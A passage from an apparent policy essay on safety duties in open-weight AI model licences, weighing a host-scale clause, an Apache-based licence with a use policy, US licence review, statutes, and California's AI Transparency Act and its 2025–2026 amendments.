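> 3. You need no permission and owe no fee. The duties end after twelve months below the figure.
>
> 4. If you pass on the Model or a fine-tuned copy, you must include this clause.
>
> 5. The developer or [a named safety organisation] may enforce this clause. If you do not correct a breach within 30 days of written notice, you may not offer the Model to outsiders until you do.

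The words "only if" make the permission depend on meeting the duties, which gives the developer a stronger claim if a court recognises copyright in the weights. The clause leaves out distilled models because their origin is much harder to prove than that of a fine-tuned copy.

Whoever runs the model has the duties. In Cursor's case this would probably be the host, Fireworks AI, which served Cursor's fine-tuned copy of Kimi K2.5. If Cursor moved the copy to machines it rented itself, the duties would pass to Cursor. Unlike Meta's ban on removing safeguards, the clause doesn't restrict safety researchers, because they don't serve 100 billion tokens a month to the public.

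### How the clause could fail

A scale clause would need to combine the usage of companies under common control, because a host could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting itself up. For example, a host that processes 300 billion tokens a month could divide them equally among four subsidiaries, leaving each with 75 billion. The clause would also need to define "common control", and it could use the definition in Apache 2.0, which is the power to direct a company's management or ownership of at least half its shares. The clause would still miss a franchise in which unrelated owners each run a small host under the same brand.

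Disputes over the count are likely to concern repeated input. Suppose a customer sends 150 million tokens, of which 90% are repeated, and receives 30 million. Leaving out the repeated tokens reduces the total from 180 million to 45 million. A host with 300 billion tokens a month could use the same method to report 75 billion and stay under the threshold, so the specimen clause specifies which tokens count. But a host that denies exceeding the threshold will never appoint the auditor, so someone still has to suspect that it has.

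The most serious weakness is that a host can switch to a rival model released under the MIT licence. If the duties cost 500,000 dollars a year, they would take about 8% of K3 sales from a host just above the threshold, but less than 1% from one that processes a trillion tokens a month. Mid-sized hosts would therefore have the most reason to switch, and a developer that expected this would have good reason not to adopt the clause. The developer could keep these hosts if its model were clearly better or if customers wanted an audited host. Developers could also agree to use the same clause, but competition authorities may object when rivals agree on terms for their customers. One developer cannot solve this problem by rewording its licence, but a statute can bind the hosts of every model.

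Some developers will prefer not to sue a large customer. Henderson and Lemley expect them to enforce terms that protect them from competitors long before they enforce terms that protect the public. The specimen clause therefore gives a second organisation the right to act. The Software Freedom Conservancy is testing a similar idea in its case against Vizio, where it argues that the buyer of a television can enforce the GPL. The second organisation would need money and technical staff, and would have only a contract claim, because any copyright would belong to the developer. The developer could also stop it from acting against a favoured host by giving that host a separate licence without the duties. A promise to publish every such exemption would at least let the public see them.

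If the developer closes down, its rights pass to creditors or a buyer, who may have no interest in safety or may sell exemptions. Hosts could continue under the original licence. The published tests would still be available, and the named organisation could still enforce them. A clause that required reports to the developer, or required the developer to issue a new test each year, would stop working.

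Ending the host's right to offer the model would severely penalise its customers, some of whom may depend on the model for urgent work. The 30 days give them some time to find another host. A fixed payment would be less severe, but American courts refuse to enforce agreed sums that look like punishment, and the developer probably loses almost nothing from a late incident report.

### A standard licence with a use policy

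Chae and colleagues' rewrite of Apache 2.0 has no size threshold and gives every user the same duties. It replaces software terms such as "source" and "object" with "model" and "output", and calls for people who modify a model to record the changes in its documentation. The permission covers "intellectual property or other rights", the same phrase as in Llama 4's licence. A new section requires everyone to follow an attached acceptable use policy and lets the developer end the licence at once for a serious breach.

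Chae and colleagues argue that voluntary terms let developers match their rules to the risk, and that governments may impose something more burdensome if developers do too little. They accept that lawsuits will be rare and would rely instead on people acknowledging the terms when they download a model, users reporting misuse, and repositories giving well-documented models badges or better visibility.

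The draft needs more work. It borrows Meta's Llama 4 use policy on the ground that it reflects current industry practice. A developer that copied the whole policy would also copy its exclusion of Europeans and its ban on military work. The draft also borrows Meta's exception for people who receive a model inside a finished product, but puts it in the section that grants the rights. Read literally, the draft would give those people no rights. The licence would also face the same competition from MIT-licensed models as the specimen.

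Chae and colleagues suggest that future rules could become stricter with a model's training compute, its test results or the scale of its deployment. They don't say who would measure deployment or how. A licence could combine their proposal with a scale clause by forbidding a short list of uses for everyone and placing the more demanding duties only on large hosts.

### Government review of licences

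In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models. The report included an option, quoted by Henderson and Lemley, for a government agency to "require review and approval of model licenses" before a developer released the weights. That agency could also require review and approval at later stages of a gradual release, as the developer learned more about the risks.

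A reviewer could have insisted on clear definitions, a real safety duty and someone able to enforce it while the weights could still be withheld. The reviewer could also have required the same minimum terms from every developer, so that rivals couldn't gain an advantage by using the MIT licence, at least if they were under US jurisdiction. But approving a licence doesn't ensure that anyone obeys it. When the NTIA asked for comments, Meta cited Llama 2's acceptable use policy as one of its protections against high-risk uses, and a reviewer could easily have accepted such a policy without asking how Meta would detect a breach. Reviewing every small model would also have delayed thousands of harmless releases.

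The NTIA did not recommend the option. It advised the government to collect evidence about open models and be ready to act, but not to restrict them yet. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July set out to encourage open-weight models. No American agency is known to have taken up licence review since.

### The case for statute

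Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to private terms because a statute goes through a political process and applies to people who never saw the licence. Private terms reflect the developer's interests and may deter researchers from useful work without stopping criminals. The terms can also lead people to believe, wrongly, that someone is dealing with misuse.

The paper concedes that private terms have some advantages. The First Amendment prevents American legislators from banning some hate speech and disinformation, but a contract may be able to forbid it. Companies may also follow a term they could probably defeat in court, to avoid the lawsuit. This second advantage favours a clause aimed at large hosts, which have the most to lose from a long public dispute.

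Their preferred statutes would mostly punish people who misuse a model. Such laws don't require a host to test its safeguards or report unintended errors. To replace the specimen clause, a legislature would have to regulate hosts directly, with its own threshold and an authority to check the count.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California tried to combine a statute with private licences in its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 to help people recognise AI-generated images, video and audio. A developer must put a hidden, machine-readable mark in such content, containing the developer's name, the system and the time, and must offer a free tool that reads the mark. The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users.

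The original wording, in ETO AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also required a developer above that threshold to bind its licensees by contract to keep the marking capability. If the developer learned that a licensee had disabled the capability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The size threshold applied only to developers, so their licences extended the duties to licensees of any size.

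The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the Act's start date from January to 2 August 2026. The contract and revocation rules came into force that day with the Act, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes. These rules lasted 59 days, until 30 September, when a new law, SB 1000, removed the user threshold and the duty to put terms in a contract, with immediate effect. Anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California may now have to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

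The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, sets out a new procedure for licensees:

1. When the developer grants a licence, it tells the licensee what the Act requires.
2. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
3. A licensee that gets a notice must fix the system or stop using it, and has 96 hours to report which it has done.
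4. If no report arrives, or the licensee has done neither, the developer informs the state's Attorney General.

The final law requires only a notice, which suits open weights much better than the 2024 text. Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable licence, so a developer that used it could hardly have revoked it within the 96 hours set by the 2024 text. Nor could the developer have added a contract term and still called the licence Apache 2.0. It can now keep the standard licence and put a notice beside it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a June analysis of the bill, explains that the bill's sponsor wanted the rules to fit common licensing practices, though the June version still required terms in the licence.

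The change also addresses part of Henderson and Lemley's criticism. They called the 2024 version "a best-effort approach with very little incentive to comply" because they doubted that anyone could enforce the licence terms. A licensee that receives a notice now has a duty under the Act itself, whether or not anybody owns the weights.

The user threshold suited open models poorly because nobody can count the users of private copies. It also failed to cover small services that do serious damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how open models made it cheap to build websites and apps that turn ordinary photos of women and children into fake nudes. The developer of such an app might never have reached a million users. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, welcomed a rule that made all developers responsible for marking the content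 their systems produce.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected in June that the bill made developers police their customers. The final law reduces that burden by expressly not requiring developers to monitor or investigate licensees. But a developer that doesn't monitor licensees will seldom learn of a breach, and monitoring exposes it to a 72-hour deadline. Someone who downloads the weights anonymously isn't an "identifiable" licensee in any case.

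Violators face a civil penalty of 5,000 dollars per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for developers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, so a developer that ignored the Act for a month could owe about 150,000 dollars. Licensees are not on that list, so one that ignored a notice for a year might owe only 5,000 dollars, unless its changes to the system also made it a developer under the Act.

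The marking rules also don't affect models that only write text, so they matter for an image generator such as Hunyuan Image 3.0 but matter little for most of the language models with scale clauses. Developers have to mark content only where this is technically feasible. According to the committee's analysis, people can remove many watermarks with a screenshot or an image editor. They can also falsely mark a genuine photograph by running it through a generator.

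The strongest provision for open weights takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the 2025 amendment, which SB 1000 left in place, a website that offers weights for download may not knowingly provide a system that fails to mark its content as the Act requires. A site like Hugging Face would then have to remove an image generator it knew did not mark its images, regardless of the model's licence or how few people used it.
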